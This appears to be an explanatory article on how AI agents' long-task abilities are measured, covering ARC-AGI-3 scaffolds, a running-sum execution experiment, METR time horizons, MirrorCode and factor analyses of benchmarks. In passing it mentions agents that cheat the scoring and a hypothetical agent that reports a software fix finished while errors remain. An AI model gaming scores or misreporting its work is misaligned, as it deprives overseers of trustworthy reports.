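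OpenAI's version changed both, keeping the private reasoning from one move to the next and compacting old material instead of cutting it off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize at first defended a single setup with no company's special settings, on the grounds of fair comparison, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. By September it was publishing both kinds of result. Its standard setup carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's scores at different settings for reasoning effort, including these four:

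| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the standard setup, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 points. With the adapter, it adds less than one, partly because the scores have almost no room to rise. The value of more reasoning depends on how much of it carries over to the next move, so the model and the scaffold don't each contribute a fixed share of the performance.

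The score in the bottom row, "none", rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. If "none" means that the model does no private reasoning, there is no reasoning to retain, so compaction or some other difference in how the adapter handles the history would have to explain most of the gain. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI gives separate scores for the two changes.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard setup. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. The setup also affects which model ranks first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with about 80%, but it is behind GPT-6.2 in ARC Prize's *Results*, at 97.72%. That list evidently uses the higher score where a model has two.

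The adapter's two main features are general ones that OpenAI also uses in its own products. They preserve what the model has seen and worked out, so these gaps don't mean that the adapter plays the games. GPT-5.6 Sol had both features when it scored 38.3%. Although that was on a different set of games, the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% is so large that most of it probably came from the better model. The most likely explanation for GPT-6 Astra's lower scores is that the standard setup made a capable model forget too much.

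Agents can also preserve progress in ordinary files. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent built on an openly available model. It writes confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files that it can still use when a new context window begins. Its best entry scored 75.56% on a competition's public leaderboard, running on a single graphics card. Frieder credits many design and training choices, so the result can't be attributed to the files alone.

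The boundary between model and scaffold can also move during a task. *PRO-LONG* (2026) adds a memory that an agent can process by running code. It came within 2 to 4 points of the strongest earlier scaffold with roughly a fifth of the tokens. When ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra in this scaffold, the model wrote a program to find routes through a maze game, then added others to handle combat, deal with moving patrols and check its predictions against what happened. These programs became part of the software around the model, although the model had written them.

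### Does the goal belong to the model or to the system?

If someone deletes the Athens agent's notes file on Tuesday night and the agent does nothing about the trip on Wednesday, it is unclear whether the model had a goal and forgot it, or whether the goal belonged to the whole system, including the notes file, and disappeared when the file was deleted.

Philosophers disagree about a similar question in people. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* contrasts two accounts of how someone pursues a single goal over time. On the proximal account, people only decide what to do next. They continue a long project because their values and circumstances stay fairly stable, and memory only informs them about their options. On the distal account, a person can decide now what to do later. Memory then preserves that decision, and the person doesn't reconsider it at every opportunity.

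The paper's test case is an unpleasant task due by Friday. The person could put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, with a growing risk that something will get in the way, yet people can plan to do it early in the week and then do it. A defender of the proximal account might reply that the task can't have been very unpleasant, that the person has worked out the rising cost of delay, or that rehearsing the task in imagination has joined its steps into one unit. The paper argues that none of these replies explains how someone carries out the plan when postponing would be easy, and concludes that memory must hold a commitment as well as facts.

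The proximal account better supports attributing the pursuit to the model. If each decision is about the next step, the model makes every important decision, and the file only provides information about the current situation. Deleting the file removes the information that a traveller wants to go to Athens, but not the model's tendency to work on whatever request is in its context. The traveller could restart the search with one sentence. Similarly, a person who loses a diary may miss an appointment, but the intention to go was the person's. A file also has no effect until a model reads it, and the Slay the Spire results hint that the same notes can affect different models differently.

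But the tendency that remains after the notes file is deleted is general, and would apply equally well to a trip to Oslo. The weights contain nothing about the Athens trip. On Tuesday night, when no model is running, only the notes file and the timer that will restart the agent remain of the pursuit. Suppose the developer keeps the file but replaces the model with another company's. The new model could read the file on Wednesday and book the trip, so the pursuit would survive the loss of the model but not the loss of the file. On the distal account, this is what we would expect if the file holds the commitment, and the goal is better attributed to the system that includes the file.

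The defender of the model can still reasonably reply that a sentence such as "pay as soon as the approval arrives" works as a commitment only if the model treats the matter as settled. If the model reconsiders whether the trip is worthwhile each time it reads the sentence, it is using the sentence as information, as the proximal account describes.

An experiment could separate these cases by giving two copies of an agent a burdensome task due by Friday and the option of postponing it each day. Both notes files would contain the same facts about the deadline and the risks, but one would also record the agent's own decision on Monday to act on Tuesday. If the copy with that record acted on Tuesday more often, the recorded decision would be influencing its behavior beyond the effect of the facts alone. The experimenter would have to make clear to the model that the decision was its own, because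 it might otherwise obey the note as an instruction from its user.

It may be best to attribute the particular goal of getting this traveller to Athens to the system, and the general tendency to pursue such goals largely to the model. Deleting the file is then a good way to stop one booking, but it reveals little about what the same model would do with another request and a better memory.

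## Planning a long task and carrying it out

An agent with a full record of its task can still fail, either because it chose the wrong steps or because it made a mistake while carrying out the right ones. On the Athens trip, paying for a non-refundable hotel before checking whether any flight arrives in time for the dinner is a planning failure. An agent that sensibly lists forty fares but copies one wrongly has failed in execution. Most long tasks require both planning and execution, so measuring execution alone requires a task that involves no planning.

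### A long task with nothing to plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated execution by giving the model both the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge is a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. The dictionary stays in the context window throughout, so the model doesn't need to have learned it in training. The plan is a sequence of words from the dictionary.

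At each turn the model receives the next word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total that starts at zero, and reports the new total. In a sample from the paper with two words per turn, the first two words, "alarm" and "coach", are worth 88 and −31, so the first total is 57. The next two, "doubt" and "cable", are worth −64 and −32, which brings the total to −39.

Sinha and colleagues scored the runs in two ways. Task accuracy at a given turn is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Turn accuracy measures whether the model correctly updated the total it last reported, even if that total was wrong. If a model reports 58 instead of 57 and then correctly subtracts 96 to reach −38, turn accuracy counts one mistake, not two.

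The main experiment used one word per turn and seven openly available models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones that had done the first step equally well, so a single-step test would have missed most of the difference.

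When the models only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers, they stayed almost perfect over long runs. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly, and it declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The difficulty seems to be keeping a changing total correct while doing something else.

### From accuracy per step to horizon length

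A simple calculation relates accuracy on one step to the length of task a model can finish. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*. It gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and *H* steps right with probability *p* multiplied by itself *H* times. The horizon length at a success rate *s* is the *H* that makes this equal to *s*:

pᴴ = s

H · ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

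For a success rate of 50%, *s* is 0.5, and the formula gives these lengths:

| Accuracy per step | Horizon length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 steps |

When *p* is close to 1, *H* is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Improving step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times longer. Scores on short tests can therefore level off while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing fast, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

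One of the formula's two assumptions is that accuracy is the same at every step and doesn't depend on what happened earlier. The results contradict this. A model with a constant accuracy of 95.5% would reach a horizon of 15 steps, but Qwen3-32B fell short of that despite being almost perfect on its first step, because its turn accuracy dropped as the run went on.

The other assumption is that the model never recovers, so a single mistake ruins the task. Task accuracy in this experiment enforces that assumption by counting a run as failed from its first mistake, even if the model later returns to the right total. Real tasks often leave more room for recovery. For example, an agent that copies a fare wrongly may notice the discrepancy at the checkout.

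Recovery can matter as much as accuracy. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves lasting damage, which extends its horizon from about 69 steps to about 693. A long horizon may therefore come from either of two different skills, rarely making mistakes or reliably finding them.

### Why errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the falling accuracy. The growing context might make each step harder regardless of its content, or the model's earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely. To separate these effects, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

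Both explanations were partly right. With an error-free history, the models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but they still became less accurate when the history contained errors.

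A plausible cause is that training rewards a model for predicting how a text is likely to continue, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency helps when the context contains good examples to imitate.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in versions of Qwen3 trained to do so with reinforcement learning. At turn 100, these models were as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Asking Gemma 3 to write out its steps did not remove it. The difference may therefore come from the training, which rewards a right answer over a likely continuation. Alternatively, the Qwen3 models may have been protected because the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approach each turn afresh.

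Some evidence supports the explanation based on the software. An ordinary model lasted longer when Sinha and colleagues showed it only its most recent turns. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a scaffold that preserved old reasoning was associated with much higher scores. The two results are compatible because the useful content of the history differs. In ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, the earlier reasoning contains rules that the model has worked out and will need again. In the running sum that Sinha and colleagues used, the model needs only the latest total, and older answers can only mislead it.

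Sinha and colleagues also looked for this pattern in published failures of agents on more realistic tasks. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent, for instance, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because an agent that lacks a necessary skill will also repeat its mistakes, even if earlier ones don't influence it.

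A last experiment gave models a whole list of words at once and asked only for the final sum. Each model's score was the longest list for which it gave the right sum at least 80% of the time. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Models that answered without written reasoning got no further than about six. Taking a majority vote over many quick answers barely helped, which suggests that the benefit of written reasoning comes from working through the steps in sequence.

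Those scores are now out of date, and models have become better at answering immediately. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's 2026 model without written reasoning on a different set of tasks. It estimates that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour. The same researchers had earlier expected models without written reasoning to pass 7 minutes by about 2028. GPT-6 Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks with a chain of dependent steps, including repeated lookups, although the study did not repeat the running-sum experiment.

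### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The experiment was partly a response to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that reason before they answer. In Sinha and colleagues' summary, the paper claimed that such models give only an illusion of thinking, since they eventually fail as a task gets longer. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models have the correct plan, because they follow it for many steps, and that they eventually fail in executing it.

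The Tower of Hanoi shows why the distinction between planning a task and carrying it out matters. A player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and one short rule generates all of them. Seven discs take 127 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. Suppose a model knows the rule, makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. It will solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven discs, 36% with ten, and practically never with fifteen. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse in the ability to reason, even though the model's grasp of the rule and its accuracy per move stay the same.

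The running-sum experiment makes this explanation credible, because it produced a collapse in a task that required no planning, but it doesn't prove that execution caused the failures in *The Illusion of Thinking*. A model that makes the right opening moves may have recalled them, or may be choosing each move without a plan for the rest. Self-conditioning is a doubtful explanation for those failures, since the Qwen3 models that reason before answering showed no sign of it in the experiment. The ordinary accumulation of mistakes remains a good candidate.

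Part of the disagreement is about the word "reasoning". If carrying out dependent steps counts as reasoning, a model that loses its place at step 500 has failed at reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues would be right that long reasoning is unreliable. But that wouldn't establish the more damaging claim that the model can't work out what to do.

Experimenters can test that claim by supplying the plan. If a model still fails at the same length, planning was probably not what limited it. Experimenters can also let the model write a program that generates the moves, so that an ordinary computer carries them out. GPT-6 Astra did something like this when it wrote a route-finding program for a maze game in ARC-AGI-3. A model that writes a correct program for a puzzle it can't solve by hand has shown that it can plan the solution but has trouble executing it.

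### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. As described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

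An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's probability of success to the human time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t))

The numbers *a* and *b* are chosen to fit the agent's results. The curve starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. It crosses 50% where ln *t* = *a*/*b*, and this value of *t* is the agent's 50% time horizon. For example, if the fitted curve gives 80% for one-hour tasks and 20% for four-hour tasks, the horizon is two hours.

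A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in 2025. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

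That pattern is hard to explain by random slips alone. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, all six attempts would turn out the same way on only about 3% of tasks, but they did so on two-thirds. The result often depended on something particular to the task, such as a fact, a method or an unusually difficult step. The formula for horizon length, in which every step is equally risky, describes the running sum much better than it describes this kind of work.

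METR also does not count tasks like the running sum as long tasks. It treats solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. By the same reasoning, adding 2,000 numbers is not a long task, since twenty people could each add a hundred. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

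### The latest values and their limits

Horizons have grown quickly. In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, at about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but within weeks considered that forecast much too low. On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

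The trend is more certain than any single value. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were hard enough to test it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured how long humans take on only five of those. The new set adds much longer tasks, but most of those times are estimates too.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the earlier results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individual testers differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons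 by 28–47%.

How long a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

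A larger doubt is whether METR's standard tasks represent real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR itself finds that agents do worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the benchmark trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

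The size of that gap is uncertain, because Naam inferred the benchmark figures from a general index of AI capability and some staff requests may have been impossible to fulfil. But other evidence also points to a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

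The November update tested the difference between clear and open-ended tasks more directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and the researchers found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's standard tasks specify exactly what the agent should achieve, whereas this one left the agent to decide what was worth building. The result suggests that models are worse at choosing what to do than at doing it, but this conclusion is tentative because there are so few tasks of this kind and no automatic way to score them.

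### Four reasons to fail the same task

A time horizon combines knowledge, planning, execution and persistence in one number. Suppose a program that merges sales records from thirty shops starts producing wrong totals, and an expert would need four hours to fix it. Four agents try to fix it, and all of them fail the final test.

One agent doesn't know that a recent version of a software library reads 03/04 as 3 April instead of 4 March, so it looks for the fault everywhere except in the dates. Another knows this but starts by rewriting the whole program and uses up its budget before finding the fault. A third finds the fault and correctly decides to change thirty files the same way, but makes a typo in one. The last agent fixes the dates and sees that the totals are still slightly wrong. It could find the second fault that causes this, but it reports the job as finished.

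As with the failed Athens booking, the remedies differ. The agent that stopped early might need only an instruction to continue, because it had an ability it did not use. But all four agents receive the same score on this task, so the curve does not show how their failures differ.

The same ambiguity affects success rates. Suppose a task requires knowledge, planning, execution and persistence, and each fails independently. An agent that manages each of them 84% of the time will pass about half of its attempts, since 0.84⁴ is 0.50. An agent that never fails at knowledge, planning or execution but gives up half the time will also pass about half. If their success rates also matched on tasks of other lengths, the two agents would have equal time horizons, although only the second fails solely because it gives up.

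METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model, checks that the model had a large enough budget, and reviews runs in which the agent may have cheated the scoring instead of doing the work. These precautions make the score a fairer estimate of what the whole system can do, but they don't divide it into parts. Because METR rescores runs in which the agent cheated, an agent's propensity to cheat can lower a score that people usually read as a measure of ability.

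The time horizon is still useful to someone deciding whether to hand over a four-hour job, who mainly wants to know whether the job will get done. But a rise in the horizon from four hours to forty could come from better knowledge or fewer typing errors, so it is not evidence that agents have become ten times more persistent.

### Working for weeks on one program

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, uses longer tasks. An agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch without seeing its source code. It can run the original program, read its documentation and see some of the tests, but it has no internet access. To pass, its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the tests the agent never sees, which on average make up about a third of the total.

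The 25 programs range from small utilities to interpreters for whole programming languages. In one of the largest tasks, the AI worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Strictly speaking, the gotree attempt failed, because even the best versions passed only 2,000 of the 2,001 tests.

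When the benchmark came out in mid-2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, but every model failed the most complex tasks (The Decoder, *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*). The developers estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs (quoted in Import AI, 2026).

Long runs like these would be nearly impossible if agents couldn't recover from mistakes. If a run took 10,000 actions and any mistake ruined it, an agent would need to get 99.993% of its actions right to have an even chance of success. In MirrorCode most mistakes are reversible, and the agent can find many of them by running the visible tests or comparing its output with the original program's. Epoch AI's scaffold includes a tool for running those tests at any time, and it compacts the history when the context window fills up.

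MirrorCode gives the model a precise goal and plenty of information about its mistakes but leaves it to design the program, whereas the running-sum experiment gives it every step but no information about its mistakes. Success on MirrorCode is good evidence of planning, unless the model saw the original code in training and remembers its structure. Epoch can't rule this out, since the programs are publicly available. But models rebuilt several programs for which a screening test found no sign of memorisation, and failed to rebuild some for which it did find signs.

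The feedback may be essential. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described another benchmark, in which models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. Epoch found little evidence that they learned from experience. A failed software test shows which output is wrong, whereas a player who loses a game has to work out which of many decisions was to blame. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

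MirrorCode is weaker evidence of persistence than 19 days of continuous work might suggest. The agent always has the original program and the failing tests to remind it of its goal and show how much remains to be done. It can submit its work whenever it likes, so continuing for days is some sign of persistence, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it would continue without those reminders. Failed runs are also ambiguous, because an agent can run out of tokens before it either finishes or gives up. Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026) reproduces Epoch's announcement of its early results, in which models were still making progress on the harder programs when they reached their token limits.

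## What patterns in benchmark scores show

METR's time horizon sums up each system in one number. Researchers can instead check whether knowledge, reasoning and agentic work are separate abilities by giving many systems many tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together.

### Finding factors in a table of scores

In this invented example, four models take two tests of knowledge and two of agentic work.

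| Model | Geography quiz | Science exam | Booking trips | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2023) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| B (2023) | 20 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| C (2026) | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| D (2026) | 60 | 50 | 80 | 70 |

The two newer models beat the two older ones on every test. Within each year, though, the model that knows more is worse at agentic work.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation, or variance, between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. Here the first component weights all four tests equally and captures 80% of the variance. The second gives the knowledge tests and the agentic tests weights of opposite sign and captures the other 20%.

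Scores on the geography quiz and trip booking have a correlation of 0.6. This correlation comes entirely from the gap between 2023 and 2026 scores, and the scores don't show what caused that gap, so the correlation isn't enough to show a common ability.

Factor analysis is a close relative that treats part of each score as peculiar to one test:

score of model i on test j = λⱼ₁fᵢ₁ + λⱼ₂fᵢ₂ + … + eᵢⱼ

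The *f* values are the model's positions on hidden factors. The loadings, λ, show how much each factor counts towards the test score, and *e* is the part of the score specific to that test, including noise. The analyst decides how many factors to keep, often using parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random numbers and keeps only factors larger than chance would produce. The analyst then names each factor by looking at the tests that load most heavily on it, so a label such as "reasoning" is an interpretation.

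### One large component and one small one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of benchmark scores for models up to the GPT-5 generation. The first component captured about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the rest.

The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Its largest positive weights were on agentic benchmarks: The Agent Company (simulated office work, 0.42), OSUniverse and OSWorld (operating a computer, 0.37 and 0.35) and the Factorio Learning Environment (building factories in a game, 0.33). Its weights were negative on two vision tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five models that scored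 highest on this component were all Anthropic's, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

This component contrasts a model's agentic performance with its performance in vision and mathematics, so it does not measure the amount of agentic ability. A model can have a high position because it is good at agentic tasks, or because it is weak at vision and mathematics for its general level. In the invented table, B and D have the same position on the second component, although D scores 40 points higher on both agentic tests.

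Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers work on improving each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

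Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though that data could also improve performance on other tasks.

In a separate comparison of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that benchmarks covering a wide span of years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The same effect raises the correlations in the invented table.

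### Why studies disagree on the number of factors

Several studies find one dominant factor in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found a first component that accounts for 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. The share fell to 77% after Krakauer subtracted the steady improvement over time. Improvement over time therefore explains some of the dominant factor, but models that score well for their release date on one test still tend to do so on the others.

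By contrast, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) extracted eight factors from the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension, graduate-level reasoning, and social and ethical judgment. Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule and a threshold for total variance. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids Kaiser's rule because it tends to keep too many factors. The choice of tests also matters. None of the eight factors concerns agentic work, but the 44 tasks involved classifying and generating text, so the analysis could hardly have found such a factor.

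Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor largely reflects the number of weights in a model. When Kearns included model size in the analysis and let it influence several abilities directly, the general factor disappeared. Methods designed for human test-takers don't account for model size because people have no equivalent variable.

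*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. It favours one general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. A factor specific to one benchmark could reflect an ability, but it could equally reflect the format of the questions or how much developers trained models for them. Many of the models are also modified copies of a few base models, so the sample provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

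After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) still rose together, as did scores on GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HumanEval (short programs). Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, belonged to neither group. This would match the divisions between knowledge, reasoning and execution, but the evidence is weak because the correlation between MATH and GPQA fell from 0.92 among eight models released up to March 2024 to 0.13 among the seven released later.

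The negative correlations between the groups are also less informative than they seem. Removing a component that weights five tests about equally forces each model's residual scores to sum to roughly zero. If the residuals vary by similar amounts on each test, their average correlation has to be about −0.25 whatever the tests measure, which is close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

### A four-axis index

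Item response theory, which examiners use for tests such as TOEFL, models the chance of success on each question. In its simplest form, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with this probability:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b),  where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. In a multidimensional version, each test-taker has several abilities, and each test has a weight for each ability.

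In September 2026, researchers used this approach to extend Epoch AI's single capability index to four axes. They included groups of people as test-takers, from average members of the public to committees of experts. They named each axis after the benchmarks that depended most purely on it.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (abstract and visual puzzles) |
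| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP Chemistry and Biology, GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro (long tasks instead of questions) |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests |

The index predicted left-out scores much better than a one-dimensional version did, so a single number clearly loses information. The axes are less certain, because only 6% of the score table was filled. A typical test-taker had about six scores, which many combinations of abilities and weights could explain equally well.

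Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. The runs still disagreed when the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill. They agreed on the axes only when the researchers also assumed that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. Four of the ten runs still placed the groups of people and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis. Both solutions fitted the scores equally well. The leading models had the same positions in both, but the comparison between agents and people changed.

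The agentic axis is some evidence that success at long tasks can differ from success at answering questions. The axes don't provide similar evidence for separating knowledge from reasoning, since one axis combines them. The fluid intelligence axis may not isolate reasoning, because human scores help to produce it. Most people do very well on its puzzles and very badly on GPQA, while many AI models show the reverse, so this axis may separate people from models more than it separates one model from another. The legacy axis partly reflects dates, because researchers had stopped running the tests most specific to it by mid-2024.

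### Do abilities add or multiply?

The four-axis index adds abilities together, so strength on one axis can make up for weakness on another. If a task truly needs knowledge, reasoning and agency, that is the wrong arithmetic. Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, give the example of solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x. A pupil needs to understand both fractions and equations, and being brilliant at one doesn't help without the other. For two abilities, the simplest versions of the rival formulas are:

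Additive: P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

Multiplicative: P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose an agent has a knowledge ability of 3 and a planning ability of −3, and all the difficulties are zero. The additive formula gives it a 50% chance of success. The multiplicative formula gives it 95.3% × 4.7%, or about 4.5%.

A multiplicative version of the four-axis index did not converge, so it never produced a stable set of abilities whose predictions could be checked against the scores. This failure is not evidence against multiplication, because there may be too few scores per test-taker to estimate the extra difficulties. A compromise formula with some interaction between abilities did converge under heavy constraints and made worse predictions, but that result does not test the multiplicative formula.

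The success of the additive version isn't strong evidence either. Tamano and colleagues review studies that generated artificial data with the multiplicative formula and then fitted both formulas to it. The errors were very similar, especially when the skills were highly correlated, as they are across AI models. The formulas differ mainly for test-takers who are strong in one skill and weak in another, and a table of models that are good or bad at everything contains few of these.

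Answers to individual questions make a better test than whole-benchmark averages. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models with up to 27 billion weights on 1,040 planning problems, each under several conditions. A formula that multiplied two abilities predicted 86.1% of held-out results correctly, compared with 84.7% for a single ability. It also scored better on measures that penalise extra complexity.

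Larger models and written reasoning improved the ability to judge local steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. They hardly affected the ability to judge the whole problem, including whether a goal is reachable at all and which conditions every solution must meet at some point.

Huang and colleagues also report that multiplying the two abilities works better than adding them, but their additive formula was at a disadvantage. It gives both abilities the same weight on every question, so only their sum matters, which makes it equivalent to a formula with a single ability. A fair comparison would use an additive formula in which each question has its own weights for the two abilities. The study is therefore decent evidence for two abilities within planning, but weaker evidence that they multiply.

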